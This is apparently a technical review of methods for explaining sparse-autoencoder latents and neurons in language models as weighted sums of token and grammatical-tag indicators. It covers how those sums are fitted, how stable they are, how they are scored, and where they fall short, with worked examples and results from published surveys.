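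*The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) gives a good reason to divide each column by its variance, which for a 0/1 column is q − q², where q is the share of ones. With an L1 penalty and columns that don't overlap, this makes the shrinkage the same for rare and common columns, but it also makes the weights noisier. No scaling equalizes shrinkage for the elastic net, so the penalty on each weight has to be adjusted instead. On one of the paper's four example datasets, the five weights that were largest under standard-deviation scaling all became zero when each column was divided by its largest absolute value, which would leave 0/1 columns unchanged.

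Describing a latent as a "past-tense feature" may therefore depend as much on the penalty and the tag set as on the network. If the tag set had no tense tags but had one for words ending in "-ed", the same latent might be described as an "-ed" feature with a few irregular verbs added.

Past tense is a better case than digits because the text contains some evidence about the tag's weight. Words like "set" and "put" have the tag in only some sentences. Many past-tense verbs are also too rare to have columns of their own, so only the tag can predict the latent's activation on them. Small classes of words provide much less of this evidence. Bondielli and colleagues point out that a few latents for particular words can cover such a class even if there is no latent for the class itself. In their test sentences where the determiner was always "the", a latent for determiners would look the same as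 a latent for "the".

### Comparing sums instead of weights

*Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* deals with the same difficulty in brain research. This 2018 paper recommends interpreting the accuracy of whole models, and comparing models with each other, rather than reading individual weights. For a linear explanation, this means fitting three sums, one with tokens only, one with tags only and one with both. Their R² values divide the explained variance into three parts:

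- what only the tags explain: R²(both) − R²(tokens)
- what only the tokens explain: R²(both) − R²(tags)
- what either could explain: R²(tokens) + R²(tags) − R²(both)

For the walked/set latent, tokens alone explained 0.82 of the variance, the past-tense tag alone 0.93, and the two together 1. The tag therefore adds 0.18 to what the tokens explain, the tokens add 0.07 to what the tag explains, and either could explain the remaining 0.75. A report should give both the 0.93 that the tag explains alone and the 0.18 that it adds to the tokens.

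The part that either the tag or the token could explain can be negative. One example is the latent that fires on every past-tense verb except "␣was", where "␣was" makes up 0.5% of positions and the other past-tense verbs make up 5%. The tag alone has an R² of 0.90 and "␣was" alone has an R² of almost 0, but together they reach 1. This shared part is therefore −0.10, because "␣was" is only useful when the tag is also in the sum.

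This comparison depends heavily on how many token terms the first sum can have. If it has only ten, it can't cover the hundreds of verbs that the tag covers, so adding the tag will raise R² a lot even if the latent responds only to particular words. The gain then shows that the tag is a compact summary of those words. We can conclude that the latent depends on something beyond the token only if the sum with both tokens and tags exceeds the token-only ceiling on held-out text.

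Even then, the comparison is uninformative for digit and capital-letter tags. The token already determines these tags, so once every token has its own column, the tags add nothing to the fit, regardless of how the network works. A more useful test removes the columns for some tokens. For example, one could fit the digit tag on text without any 7s and then check whether its weight predicts the activation on "7". Success would show that the latent treats 7 like the other digits, as a "digit feature" should. The same test works for past tense if the fitting text leaves out a random selection of verbs.

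### Refitting on resampled text

A sum may also change depending on which documents are sampled. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure this kind of variation for image classifiers. They draw 100 bootstrap datasets from the original images, each the same size as the original and with repeats allowed. They run the explanation method on each one and count how often it returns each concept. Their set of candidate explanations consists of the most frequent concepts that together account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. On neurons in ResNet-50, one method gave fairly stable and concrete concepts, while another gave more varied and abstract ones, such as "fostering".

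Their methods return one concept per run. For a weighted sum, one would record how often each term appears across runs and how much its weight varies. Resampling whole documents is also better than resampling single positions, because positions in the same document aren't independent. A name that occurs in only one document will be missing from about 37% of the resampled datasets, so its term can appear in at most about 63% of the sums, even if the name occurs many times in that document.

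If two tags are nearly interchangeable, one may appear in 60 of 100 runs and the other in the remaining 40. Neither looks stable, even though every sum includes one of them, so it makes sense to count related terms together as well as separately.

Resampling measures sampling noise, so it cannot detect a preference that comes from the penalty. In the digit example, L1 would select the tag in all 100 runs, even though nine token weights fit equally well. Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the chance that their candidate set contains the right concept. The proof assumes that this concept beats every other by some fixed margin, so the bound does not apply when two descriptions are equivalent.

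Each weight should also come with its term's frequency. If the activations on a token vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 1, ten independent occurrences give a standard error of about 0.32 on its weight, while 1,000 give 0.03. Frequency also affects how much a term contributes to the variance of the weighted sum. Ignoring correlations with other terms, a term with weight w that occurs at a fraction q of positions contributes w²(q − q²). A past-tense tag with a weight of 1 at 5% of positions contributes 0.0475. "␣whispered", with a weight of 4 at 0.001% of positions, contributes 0.00016, about 1/300 as much, even though a list sorted by weight would put it first.

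### Weights without a direct relation

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn that a predictor can have a large weight even if it is unrelated to the target. In their simplest example, one channel of a brain recording contains the target signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and a second channel contains only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the best weights are 1 and −1, equal in size even though the second channel contains none of the signal. In another example, the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one.

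Penalizing large weights doesn't solve this problem. Haufe and colleagues simulated recordings with 64 channels and compared the weights of several classifiers with the true strength of the signal in each channel. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with a squared penalty. It rose to at least 0.96 after they converted the weights into a measure of how each channel varies with the classifier's output.

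These classifiers predict an experimental condition from brain measurements. Probes on language models similarly predict a property of the text from the model's activations, so the warning applies fully to them. If one latent fires on past-tense verbs and on quotations, and another fires only on quotations, a past-tense probe will give the second a negative weight to cancel the first's response to quotations. Bondielli and colleagues ranked latents by their positive weights in such probes, and they caution that these weights aren't direct causal evidence.

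A linear explanation predicts a feature's activation from tokens and tags, so it is what Haufe and colleagues call a forward model. They argue that a forward model's weights are interpretable because a weight is clearly nonzero only where the measurement is statistically related to the property. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) concludes that such models also support unambiguous causal statements if the experimenter controls the stimulus. The direction of cause is certainly right for a language model, which computes its activations from the tokens. But ordinary text is not a controlled experiment, and tags measure grammar only approximately.

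The heartbeat problem can recur because those measurements are approximate. Suppose that a latent is 2 on every real past-tense verb, and that the tagger also labels the adjective "sacred" as a past-tense verb because of its ending. The tag column is then real tense plus an error, like the first channel, and the column for "␣sacred" contains only the error, like the second. The best sum is 2 × past − 2 × sacred. The latent doesn't respond to "sacred", and the −2 only corrects the tagger's error. This weight looks the same as the −2 that marked "␣was" as a real exception, and they can only be told apart by reading the sentences.

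A property can also be related to the feature and have a weight of zero. *The right tool for the right question* (2017) works through an example with four variables that all vary with a fifth. When the fifth is used to predict each of the four separately, every weight is nonzero, and the largest is −12/5. When the four are used together to predict the fifth, one has a weight of 1 and the others have weights of exactly 0, including the one that had −12/5. These are the weights for unlimited data, so the zeros aren't due to a small sample. A token or tag missing from a linear explanation may therefore still be strongly related to the feature.

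For a single target, Haufe and colleagues' conversion amounts to the covariance of each predictor with the model's output, and for an unpenalised least-squares fit the target can replace that output. For a 0/1 column, this covariance is q(m − M), where q is the fraction of positions where the indicator is 1, m is the mean activation at those positions, and M is the mean over all positions. Reporting each term's mean activation beside its weight and frequency is therefore enough. A reader would then see that the latent does not fire on "sacred" or "␣was", and that it fires on "walked" even when "walked" has no weight.

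Mean activations can't separate the effects of properties that tend to occur together, and Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that forward models can't either. Suppose that a latent's activation is 1 throughout narrative passages and 0 elsewhere, whatever the tense. If 60% of past-tense verbs and 20% of other tokens are in such passages, a sum with only a past-tense term will give that term a weight of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The weight correctly predicts a higher average activation on past-tense verbs, but changing "walked" to "walks" within a passage wouldn't change the activation.

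Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found a similar gap between regression and intervention at the next step, from latents to the model's output. They regressed the output on a latent's activation and used the slope to predict the effect of setting the latent to zero. When zeroing the latent had any effect, the slope predicted the right direction only 17–35% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 91–97% for predictions from the model's gradients. One reason is that the slope includes the effects of everything that normally varies with the latent, whereas the intervention changes only the latent.

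The danger is probably smaller for a tag's weight. Guo and colleagues also steered the models by adding a latent's direction to their internal vectors, and these changes lay almost entirely outside the variation in the observed prompts. Changing "walked" to "walks" usually produces another ordinary sentence, so this is a practical way to check whether the latent responds to tense or to narrative.

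## Surveys of many features against single tokens and tags

Checking one latent by hand takes time, and a single autoencoder can have more than 100,000 of them. Several groups have therefore run a simpler test on many features, comparing each feature with one token or one tag at a time. A close match means that a sum with a single term describes the feature well. The reported share of features that match varies widely between studies, partly because the researchers chose features differently and partly because they defined a match differently.

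### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee and colleagues first asked whether separately trained networks end up with the same neurons. They used five copies of GPT-2 small (12 layers) and five of GPT-2 medium (24 layers). The copies of each model differ only in their random seed. For every neuron in the first copy, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated most closely with its own over 100 million tokens. They averaged these four correlations, subtracted the average they got from random mixtures of neurons, and called the neuron universal if the difference was more than 0.5.

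In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, another small model, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

After inspecting many of the universal neurons by hand, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests to classify them. Each test gives every token a yes-or-no label y. Some labels depend only on the token's spelling, such as whether it is all capitals or contains a digit. Others come from spaCy and cover part of speech, grammatical role and word form. A test's score is

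1 − [(1 − β) Var(a | y = 0) + β Var(a | y = 1)] / Var(a)

where β is the fraction of tokens with the label.

This equals the R² of a one-term sum, as mentioned earlier, because such a sum can make only two predictions, one for y = 0 and one for y = 1, and least squares sets each to the mean activation of its group. The squared error that remains is the variance within the groups, which is the expression in square brackets. If m₁ and m₀ are the two means, the total variance is the variance within the groups plus β(1 − β)(m₁ − m₀)², so the score also equals

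R² = β(1 − β)(m₁ − m₀)² / Var(a)

The second form shows why rare tokens tend to score badly on neurons. Suppose a neuron averages 3 on "␣on", with a standard deviation of 0.5, and averages 0 everywhere else, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If "␣on" makes up 1% of tokens, the score is 0.88. If it makes up 0.01%, the score is 0.08, even though the neuron responds to it in the same way. The small fluctuations on all the other tokens now account for most of the variance. A latent with the same response to "␣on" but a value of exactly zero on all other tokens would score 0.97 in both cases. A survey that applied the same cut-off to neurons and latents would therefore favor latents, especially for rare tokens.

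A test can also score well because its label overlaps with the right one. If "the" makes up 5% of tokens and all determiners make up 9%, a neuron that is 1 on "the" and 0 elsewhere gets a score of 0.53 for the determiner tag. The test for "the" would score 1, so comparing the two scores identifies the right label. But if a neuron responds to fifty particular past-tense verbs, no single-word test will score well, and the past-tense tag may score highest even though the neuron doesn't respond to hundreds of other past-tense verbs.

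Gurnee and colleagues sorted the universal neurons into families:

| Family | What the neurons respond to | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | one word or part of a word | mostly the first two layers |
| Position | distance from the start of the text | the first three layers |
| Previous-token | the token before the current one | most often layers 4–6 |
| Syntax | negation, plurals, verb forms | spread through the network |
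| Semantic | a topic, place or type of document | not stated |

Unigram neurons were the most common type. Some are alphabet neurons, which fire most strongly on a single letter and less strongly on tokens that begin with it. Eighteen of the 26 English letters had universal alphabet neurons. A weighted sum describes such a neuron well, with one term for "begins with b" and an additional term for "b" itself, while a test with one indicator captures only part of the pattern.

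The previous-token family shows how much a survey's findings depend on its list of tests. After finding one neuron that seemed to depend only on the previous token, Gurnee and colleagues reran their single-word tests with every label shifted by one position and found many more such neurons. Topics were harder to test because the researchers had no reliable labels. They used each document's source and topics from an automatic model instead, and they acknowledge that this leaves many interpretable neurons undiscovered.

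All these families come from the 1–5% of neurons that recur across seeds, called universal neurons. These usually have a large negative constant in their input, so they are off on most tokens and occasionally fire strongly. The values of other neurons before the activation function usually follow something close to a bell curve, and a rare token can explain little of the variance in such values. Even a label that picked out exactly the highest 1% would account for only about 7% of it. A label that covered half of all tokens could account for 64%, so a broad tag could explain more than a single word, but either would have to line up perfectly with the neuron's values to reach these figures. The survey therefore gives a good picture of which kinds of token and tag neurons exist, but probably makes the number of neurons that a short sum could describe look far too high.

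### Latents that respond to single tokens

One would expect latents to do better than neurons on these tests, since the point of an SAE is to separate what neurons mix. *Tokenized SAEs* examines a public autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. It tests the latents on single tokens, or unigrams, each fed to the model with nothing before it except the marker that starts a text. The paper gives three percentages for this layer, and they are easy to misread because the last two are shares of the first:

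- 76% of the latents respond to at least one token on its own.
- For 39% of that 76%, or about 30% of all latents, the token with the strongest response "matched".
- For 66% of that 76%, or about half of all latents, at least one of the activating tokens matched.

The paper introduces the figures as a test of predicting which input tokens will activate a latent. The post that first presented *Tokenized SAEs* describes the same idea as using a latent's response to isolated tokens to predict where it will fire in longer prompts. A match therefore probably means that the latent also fires on that token in ordinary text. The meaning of the remaining 24% is also uncertain, because the paper says that no single token activates these latents, while the post gives about 24% as the share that respond to no short sequence of tokens. The group described in the post should be smaller, since some latents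 respond only to a pair of words.

The 76% is an upper limit on the share of single-token latents, and probably a loose one. GPT-2 has some 50,000 tokens, and a latent that mostly depends on context still counts if it responds to just one of them in isolation. The token's position may also raise the figure. Bondielli and colleagues found latents in LLaMA-3-8B that were active on "I" at the start of their test sentences. When they put "1." in front, the activity moved to the "1". Such a latent could respond to almost any token fed in alone, because that token comes first, even if the latent has no preference for particular words.

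The 30% and the 50% are more useful because they also involve predicting where the latent fires. *Tokenized SAEs* also estimates that 35–45% of latents mainly rebuild common unigrams, which falls roughly between those two figures. For common bigrams, or pairs of adjacent tokens, the estimate is almost 70%. If that is right, many latents need terms for pairs of tokens as well as single ones.

The paper attributes this to the text used to train autoencoders. In OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as others. An autoencoder can reduce its total error most by rebuilding the common sequences well, and its error is in fact lower on more frequent tokens. Very common tokens then tend to get their own latent, while rarer tokens share one with tokens of similar meaning. A linear explanation would need one term for the first kind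 of latent and several for the second.

A small hand-labelled sample gives a better sense of what these latents are like. Of the first 21 latents in a layer-8 autoencoder for GPT-2, nine responded to a single token, such as "told" or "example". Another four responded to a small set of tokens:

- numbers
- "weeks", "months" and "years"
- "solved", "addressed" and "resolved"
- "Anglo", "Alred" and "Pf"

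A number tag would suit the first set. A past-tense tag would fit the third very poorly, because it would also predict activity on every other past-tense verb. The last set has no obvious property in common, so only token weights would work. Three more latents responded to pairs, such as the "s" in "20s". The other five depended at least partly on wider context or had no clear pattern. With only 21 latents and debatable labels, these counts are illustrative, but they show that even simple latents can differ in how much tokens and tags each explain.

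The proportions also depend on the autoencoder's design. In small autoencoders, latents seldom correspond to individual tokens, because there are too few latents for each token to have its own. As the dictionary grows, each latent responds strongly to fewer tokens. *Tokenized SAEs* proposes adding a separate learned vector for each token to the decoder's output, so that the latents don't have to reconstruct the token themselves. In autoencoders with this addition, fewer than 5% of the latents responded strongly to any single token. They were trained on the same layer of the same network as the autoencoders without it, so a figure like "40% of latents stand for single tokens" describes a particular autoencoder rather than GPT-2 itself.

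### A random sample from a recent model

GPT-2 small is very weak by current standards. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed latents from layer 21 of a much larger and more recent model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base. It also avoided the selection problem in the GPT-2 neuron survey by drawing 1,000 latents at random from a dictionary of 65,536 and keeping all of them in the count.

For each latent, a language model judged ten strongly activating passages from different documents. A latent passed if one idea or function explained at least six of the ten and no surface rule was enough to explain the pattern. Surface rules included exact tokens, fixed phrases, names, punctuation and local syntax, so a latent for "told" would fail, and one for past-tense verbs probably would too. In an autoencoder trained on single positions, 172 of the 1,000 latents passed, which gives an estimate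 of roughly 15–20% for the whole dictionary.

Tokens and tags do not necessarily describe the other 83%. A latent also failed if the judge found no rule that covered enough of its passages, and those latents may be the ones that a short sum describes worst. The judge also saw only strong activations, so a latent that fires most strongly on "told" and weakly on a hundred other verbs could look as if it fires only on "told".

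Training on averages over 32 to 512 tokens, instead of single positions, doubled the share that passed, to 34.8%. This fits the explanation in *Tokenized SAEs*, since averaging over a passage leaves less of any one word to rebuild. Wang and colleagues also show why the distinction matters in practice, with a latent that fires on "wait" whether or not the text revises a plan.

### One latent or a group for each part of speech

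Both GPT-2 surveys start from a feature and look for a word or tag that matches it, whereas Bondielli and colleagues started from the tags. For each of the 17 parts of speech in their treebank, they trained a probe on LLaMA-3-8B's latents at layer 30 and ranked the latents by their positive weights. They then took latents from the top of the list until 95% of the words with that tag activated at least one of them. Combining the 17 groups gives the 498 latents that did nearly as well as the full set.

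We can calculate the number of latents in each group from the reported percentages. We can also use the reported figures to work out how many of the 17 groups have at least one active latent on a typical word of each part of speech. If each part of speech had its own latents, that number would be close to 1.

| Part of speech | Latents in the group | Groups active on a typical word |
|---|---|---|
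| Coordinating conjunction | 4 | 3.7 |
| Determiner | 11 | 2.8 |
| Preposition | 16 | 2.8 |
| Noun | 34 | 2.8 |
| Interjection | 38 | 9.9 |
| Verb | 52 | 3.1 |
| Proper noun | 60 | 3.6 |
| Adjective | 81 | 3.1 |

No single latent here covers a whole part of speech, and each part of speech's group of latents is also active on other words. On a typical noun, nearly two other groups are active along with the noun group. Results were similar on short test sentences such as "I see the dog", where the right group was active on 94% of the words but only 19% of all group activations were correct.

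The group sizes should be interpreted with care, because latents for particular words can together cover a small class such as determiners. Even when a group covers 95% of words, a single latent could cover most of them. For determiners, coordinating conjunctions and pronouns, one latent had a much larger weight in the probe than any other, and to a lesser extent this was also true for verbs. Adjectives, adverbs and proper nouns had no such latent. The size of a weight partly reflects the scale of the latent's activations, so a large weight doesn't prove that a latent is a "determiner latent", but these few latents are the obvious candidates. Bondielli and colleagues have released the activations matched to the treebank's tags, so it would be fairly easy to fit a sum of tokens and tags to each candidate.

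Replacing half of the 498 selected latents with random ones lowered the part-of-speech classifier's accuracy from 0.87 to 0.69, and replacing all of them lowered it to 0.24. The selected latents therefore carry much more information about part of speech than other latents do.

It is less clear that this information goes beyond the token. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that word identity plays a minor role, because the probe did much worse when every word was given a random part of speech. This control shows that the probe does more than memorize an arbitrary list of words. However, they also trained a probe on the model's input embeddings, which are the same for a token in every sentence. Its accuracy was 0.88, the same as that of the probe on the layer-30 latents, while a probe on the full layer-30 vector reached 0.92. A probe that doesn't see the rest of the sentence can therefore identify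 the part of speech just as often as the probe on the latents, because most English words usually have the same one. So a latent could match the noun tag very well and still respond only to the token.

### Latents that are active much of the time

Most latents in these surveys are inactive at nearly every position. Sun and colleagues studied the exceptions, which they call dense latents, defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. They surveyed every layer of Gemma 2 2B, using autoencoders with about 16,000 latents each. No single word except perhaps "the" is common enough to account for a dense latent, so a broad tag seems a more promising description.

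The best tag was the class of "meaningful words" described earlier, with a ranking score of about 0.8, but a score that high can still leave most of the variance unexplained. For two yes-or-no variables, the ranking score equals (1 + p₁ − p₀)/2, where p₁ is the fraction of meaningful words among the tokens where the latent is on, and p₀ is the fraction among those where it is off. A score of 0.8 therefore means a difference of 0.6. If the latent is on for 30% of tokens and half of all tokens are meaningful words, p₁ would be 0.92 and p₀ would be 0.32. The R² for predicting whether the latent is on would be 0.6² × (0.3 × 0.7)/(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.30. The tag would leave 70% of that variance unexplained, not counting variation in how strongly the latent fires.

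Sun and colleagues sorted a latent into this class if its score was above 0.75. A few latents also passed the test for another class, and most other classes, including those for position in the text, took priority over this one. Their chart may therefore slightly undercount the latents that this tag predicts. But they tested each description separately, so the overlap could equally mean that position explains part of what the tag seemed to explain. For example, sentences often begin with function words, so a latent that tracks the start of a sentence will correlate somewhat with part of speech. A regression with terms for both would separate their effects to the extent that position and part of speech vary independently in the text.

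Many dense latents also come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. In one such pair in layer 2, one latent fires on meaningful words, and the other fires on proper nouns and words like "the" and "in". The two seem to represent the positive and negative sides of one quantity. It may be better to fit a single sum to the difference between their activations than to fit each latent separately, since each is zero over the half of the range that the other covers.

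With all their classes combined, Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents. They chose their cut-offs as reasonable values for illustration, and other cut-offs would change the exact shares.

### How the matches change with depth

Despite their differences, the surveys all found simple token features most often near the input. Unigram neurons in GPT-2 medium are mostly in the first two layers. In GPT-2 small, *Tokenized SAEs* found more single-token responses in early layers and more responses to token pairs in later ones, where attention has had more opportunities to combine information from several positions. In Gemma 2 2B, the dense latents that track part of speech appear mainly in the first five layers. The middle layers have more latents for ideas in the text, and latents in the last layers mostly control the output.

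Grammar follows this pattern less neatly. Syntax neurons in GPT-2 medium occur throughout the network. In LLaMA-3-8B, Bondielli and colleagues needed 530 latents to cover all the parts of speech at layer 2, 501 at layer 15 and 498 at layer 30. Some groups changed much more than the total. The group for prepositions shrank from 71 latents to 35 and then 16, while the one for proper nouns grew from 22 to 47 and then 60. The early groups were also the least specific, with more of them active on the same word. One possible reason for the difference from Gemma is that Sun and colleagues looked only at dense latents, so their survey would miss a part of speech spread over dozens of sparser ones.

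A feature in a late layer may match a token even if that layer computed nothing about the token. Each layer adds to the vector x without erasing what was there, so part of the token's original embedding may still be present many layers later, and an autoencoder has to reconstruct that part too. Even a network with random weights passes on some token information this way, so the share of features that match is more informative when compared with the share for an untrained network.

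For late neurons, too, a match can be far from a description of what the neuron responds to. In the second half of GPT-2 medium, nearly all the universal neurons raise or lower the probability of some set of next tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons which lower the probability of a year, such as "1970", are much more active when the next token is a year. An indicator for "the next token is a year" would therefore help predict these neurons' activations. But the neurons have no access to the next token, so they must be responding to something earlier in the text that makes a year likely.

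## Scores on unseen text and the baselines they must beat

Most latents are zero at nearly every position, and an explanation of such a feature can score high on one common metric and low on another. R² and correlation compare predicted activations with actual ones, while precision and recall depend only on whether each is on or off. Precision is the fraction of an explanation's "on" predictions that are correct, and recall is the fraction of the feature's active positions where the explanation predicts "on". The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low.

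Suppose a latent is active at 100 positions in a million. Its activation is 10 at ten of them and 1 at the other 90. The table gives the scores of three one-term sums on this text, each with its best-fitting weight and constant.

| Positions the term covers | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the ten strong ones | 1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| all 100 active ones | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
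| all 100 active ones and 900 others | 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The narrow sum misses 90% of the active positions but still has the highest R², because the ten strong positions account for 1,000 of the 1,090 units of squared activation. The sum that covers exactly the active positions has perfect precision and recall, but it predicts 1.9 at all of them, so its R² is only 0.33. The narrow and broad sums have the same F1, although the narrow sum explains 92% of the variance and the broad sum explains 3%.

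Which score matters more depends on the claim being made. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a latent's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation, so failing to explain a strong activation is a worse error than failing to explain a weak one. Someone who wants to know when the latent is on needs precision and recall.

Fitting the broad sum on active positions alone would change only one of these scores, R². The sum would then predict 1.9 at all 1,000 positions it covers, and its R² would fall to −2.65.

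### Precision depends on the sample

Many evaluations use equal numbers of active and inactive examples instead of running text. This can hide false alarms, as it did for the "2000" neuron described earlier. The broad sum in the table makes nine false alarms for every correct prediction, but a random sample of 100 inactive positions would contain an average of only 0.09 false alarms, so the sum's precision on a balanced sample would nearly always be 1.

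To convert between the two, let q be the fraction of positions where the feature is on, r the recall, and f the fraction of inactive positions where the explanation wrongly predicts "on". Then

precision = rq / (rq + f(1 − q))

In a balanced sample, where q is 0.5, an explanation with a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 has a precision of 0.9. If the feature is on at one position in 1,000 in ordinary text, the same explanation has a precision of about 0.009 on that text.

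Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation that covers every "stop" still gets a high score under the method of Bills and colleagues. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse with larger autoencoders, whose features are rarer and more specific. Bricken and colleagues note that the method mixes a feature's strongest examples with random text, so for a sparse feature it mainly tests whether an explanation separates large activations from zero. In their own test, they draw half the examples from across the range of activations, then reweight the results to correct for the extra active tokens.

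### Token scores without a fit

The same 2023 work contains an early relative of the linear explanation, with weights that come from token frequencies instead of a regression. Bricken and colleagues wanted a number that would be high on a particular kind of text, such as DNA sequences. For a string s, they computed log(P(s | context) / P(s)), which measures how much more likely the string is in that kind of text than in the training data as a whole. For P(s), they multiplied the frequencies p(t) of the string's tokens. When the probability in the context is also a product, the logarithm turns into a sum with one term per token:

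score(s) = Σ [log P(t | context) − log p(t)]

Each token therefore has a fixed weight. For base64, a way of writing data with 64 letters, digits and symbols, each permitted character has a probability of 1/64 and any other character 10⁻¹⁰. If "fr" makes up one token in 100,000 (an invented figure), its weight is log(100,000/64²), or 3.2. If "␣the" makes up 3% of tokens, its weight is about −32, because its leading space is not a base64 character.

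A feature can also respond to earlier tokens, so the proxy uses whichever run of tokens ending at the current position has the highest score. This amounts to a running total that restarts whenever it falls below zero:

Sₜ = wₜ + max(0, Sₜ₋₁)

In a French sentence, "fr" might score 3.2. After five base64 tokens with the same weight, it would score 19.2. For Arabic and Hebrew, Bricken and colleagues instead checked whether each character belonged to the script, so those proxies are nearly on/off.

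They then compared each proxy with the latent that was most active on that kind of text:

| Kind of text | Correlation | Correlation squared | Likely source of mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.8 | 0.64 | the proxy misses sequences with spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.55 | other latents cover the prefix "al-" and the first part of split letters |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.30 | another latent covers the first part of many letters |
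| base64 | 0.38 | 0.14 | the proxy also covers hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent |

A low score here often reflects a poor explanation of a clear feature. In all but two of the displayed cases where the DNA latent and its proxy disagreed, the latent did indicate DNA. One example was "TGG AGT", which contains a space that is not in the proxy's four-letter alphabet.

Precision also rose with activation strength. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens where the Arabic latent was active. The share was only 25% among the latent's weakest activations and 98% among activations above 5. Bricken and colleagues chose these latents because their contexts are easy to define in code, so the figures are weak evidence about typical latents. A latent for text about fantasy games, for example, would have no such code-based proxy.

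### Explanations made of token patterns

An explanation of a pattern such as "don't stop" must be able to combine tokens. Gao and colleagues used lists of short token sequences, in which a wildcard can match any token. These lists are less expressive than English, but a program can check them against a lot of text with little compute, which makes it practical to measure precision.

The procedure starts from up to 16 texts where the latent is active. It removes tokens from the beginning of each text for as long as the latent stays on at half strength or more. It then replaces each remaining token in turn with padding, a filler token, and makes that position a wildcard if the latent is still on. It also adds padding at the front to test whether the pattern depends on absolute position in the text. It measures recall on another 16 texts where the latent is active.

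The results varied widely between latents. One explanation had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. On GPT-2 small, the explanations worked best for autoencoders with many latents in total and few active at each position.

This trend reversed at the extreme. In an autoencoder with 2,048 latents and 512 active at every position, the average latent is on for a quarter of all tokens. Gao and colleagues found such latents easy to "explain" because almost any pattern will coincide with them. They point out that this is a weakness of scores based only on whether a latent is on or off. A latent that is always on would have a precision and recall of 1 under the explanation "every token", even if its activation varied widely for unknown reasons.

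As the number of active latents rose, token patterns fit the latents less well, but two other measures improved: single latents that matched known concepts became easier to find, and removing a latent affected fewer of the model's output predictions. So a latent that token patterns fit poorly may still be a good unit of analysis. It may respond to something that short token sequences can't express.

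Weak activations cause some of the misfit. Gao and colleagues compared autoencoders that keep only the k largest latents with ReLU autoencoders of the same size and similar sparsity. Token patterns had more than 1.5 times the recall and at least 0.9 times the precision on the first kind that they had on the ReLU autoencoders. Keeping only the largest latents removes many small activations that no simple pattern would predict.

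### What a sum of indicators cannot express

A cut-off at zero lets a weighted sum express "both conditions", as the latent for capitalised past-tense verbs showed earlier. But no cut-off at zero can produce "exactly one of the two". Imagine a latent that detects agreement errors. Let x be 1 if the subject is plural and y be 1 if the verb has its plural form. The latent should be on for "the dogs barks" and "the dog bark", where exactly one indicator is 1, and off for "the dog barks" and "the dogs bark". A clipped sum has the form

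max(0, b + ux + vy)

It must be zero when neither indicator is 1, so b can't be positive. It must be on when only one is, so b + u and b + v must both be positive. When both are 1, the value is

b + u + v = (b + u) + (b + v) − b

Since −b is zero or more, the response to "the dogs bark" is at least as large as the other two responses added together. The weighted sum would therefore respond most strongly to a phrase that contains no error. If the four combinations are equally common, the best weighted sum has an R² of 0, with or without a cut-off.

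Adding a column for each pair of conditions would solve the problem, because x + y − 2xy is 1 when exactly one condition holds and 0 otherwise, but 2,000 tokens and tags form about two million pairs. The network can avoid this limit by using more than one layer. An earlier neuron can compute whether both conditions hold, and a later one can subtract twice its output from x + y.

The logical formulas that Mu and Andreas used can express the condition that exactly one of x and y holds, as (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y). But a search that only adds one word or tag at a time to an existing formula will never reach this one, because each half contains both x and y.

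### Skip-grams, absences and counts

Features in attention layers show that such combinations occur in practice. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which computes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens and the current one. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, trained an autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and described its latents with three kinds of rule:

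- A skip-gram rule requires one token now and another anywhere earlier. One latent fires on "then" if "If" came before it.
- An absence rule lowers the activation if some other token appeared. A latent for "com" after "://", the end of a web address, responds less if "twitter" is in the text.
- A counting rule depends on how often a token appeared. One latent tends to be stronger when "games" has occurred several times.

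A skip-gram needs only a pair column in a linear explanation: "token is 'then'" together with "'If' occurred earlier". Absences and counts are harder because tokens compete for a head's attention. In a simple case, n earlier tokens each push the latent up by 1, m others push it down by 1, and all receive equal attention. The average is

(n − m) / (n + m)

The value is 1 with one token of the first kind and none of the second, distracting kind. It is 0 with one of each, and 0.5 with three of the first and one of the second. After the cut-off, the latent is on only if tokens of the first kind outnumber those of the second. Its strength depends on the ratio of the two counts, which no short sum of indicators can reproduce.

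Friedman and colleagues derived skip-gram rules from the network's parameters and tested them on 100 latents per head. Around 100 rules were enough to describe most of the latents well, though the fit was generally worse in later layers. For each latent, they used the 100 texts with the highest activations and 100 random texts where the latent was zero, and kept half for evaluation. The sample is balanced, so precision on ordinary text could be far lower.

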